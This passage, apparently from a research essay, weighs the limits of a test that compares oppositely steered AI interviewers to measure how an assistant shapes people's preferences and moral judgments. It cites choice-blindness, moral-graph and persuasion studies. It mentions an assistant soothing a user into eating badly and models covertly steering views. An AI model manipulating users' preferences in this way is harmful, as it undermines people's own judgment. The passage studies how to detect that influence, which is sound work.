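The formula also misses some kinds of influence because it compares averages. An elicitor that was equally likely to push Ruth towards either view might not change her expected preference, so its measured influence would be zero. The same problem arose with the child with two unpredictable parents. The second constraint has a different weakness because it uses the person's final preferences to evaluate events. Alice's assistant would satisfy it even after soothing her into eating badly.

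### What the test would miss

The two copies could share a bias. Because both came from the same language model, both might talk about habits in terms of productivity. This might lower endorsement of late starts by 20 points in each group, leaving the gap between the groups unchanged. An elicitor built on another model or the human interviewer might reveal the bias, unless they shared it too. All the elicitors might also presuppose that one of the habits is a mistake. In the moral graph, every participant had to describe a value as something they pay attention to. Comparing two interviewers who both follow that format could not show how it affects people who think in rules.

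A small gap is weak evidence of safety. The copies may have been bad at steering, and a more capable model might find a method they missed. An average can also hide a vulnerable minority like the one in the experiment with simulated users. Developers could compare results for people who were unsure of their view beforehand, but they would first have to ask how sure people were, and asking might make them less sure.

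The test also influences the people who take part. Some translators would leave with a view of their work that a machine had been rewarded for giving them. Hearing both sides and having the experiment explained might undo some of this influence, but the choice-blindness experiments don't show how well such explanations work.

Researchers have tried some parts of the test on higher-order judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order of cases changed people's endorsement of moral principles, with mixed results. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered people rules for making their own choices alongside the opposite rules, which is close to using a decoy for a higher-order judgment. For the moral graph, people judged which way of deciding was wiser, but researchers did not compare stories written to support opposite conclusions. The repeat interviews about kidneys measure noise in moral choices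 but not in judgments about one's own desires.

The nearest precedent for the opposed elicitors is the persuasion experiments, in which researchers assigned AI systems a position to argue on public policy. Those systems were openly trying to persuade, whereas Ruth's assistant would be asking what she thinks. Reversing half of the stories in a moral graph would be an easy first step towards testing this less open kind of influence, since the participants, values and voting procedure could stay the same.
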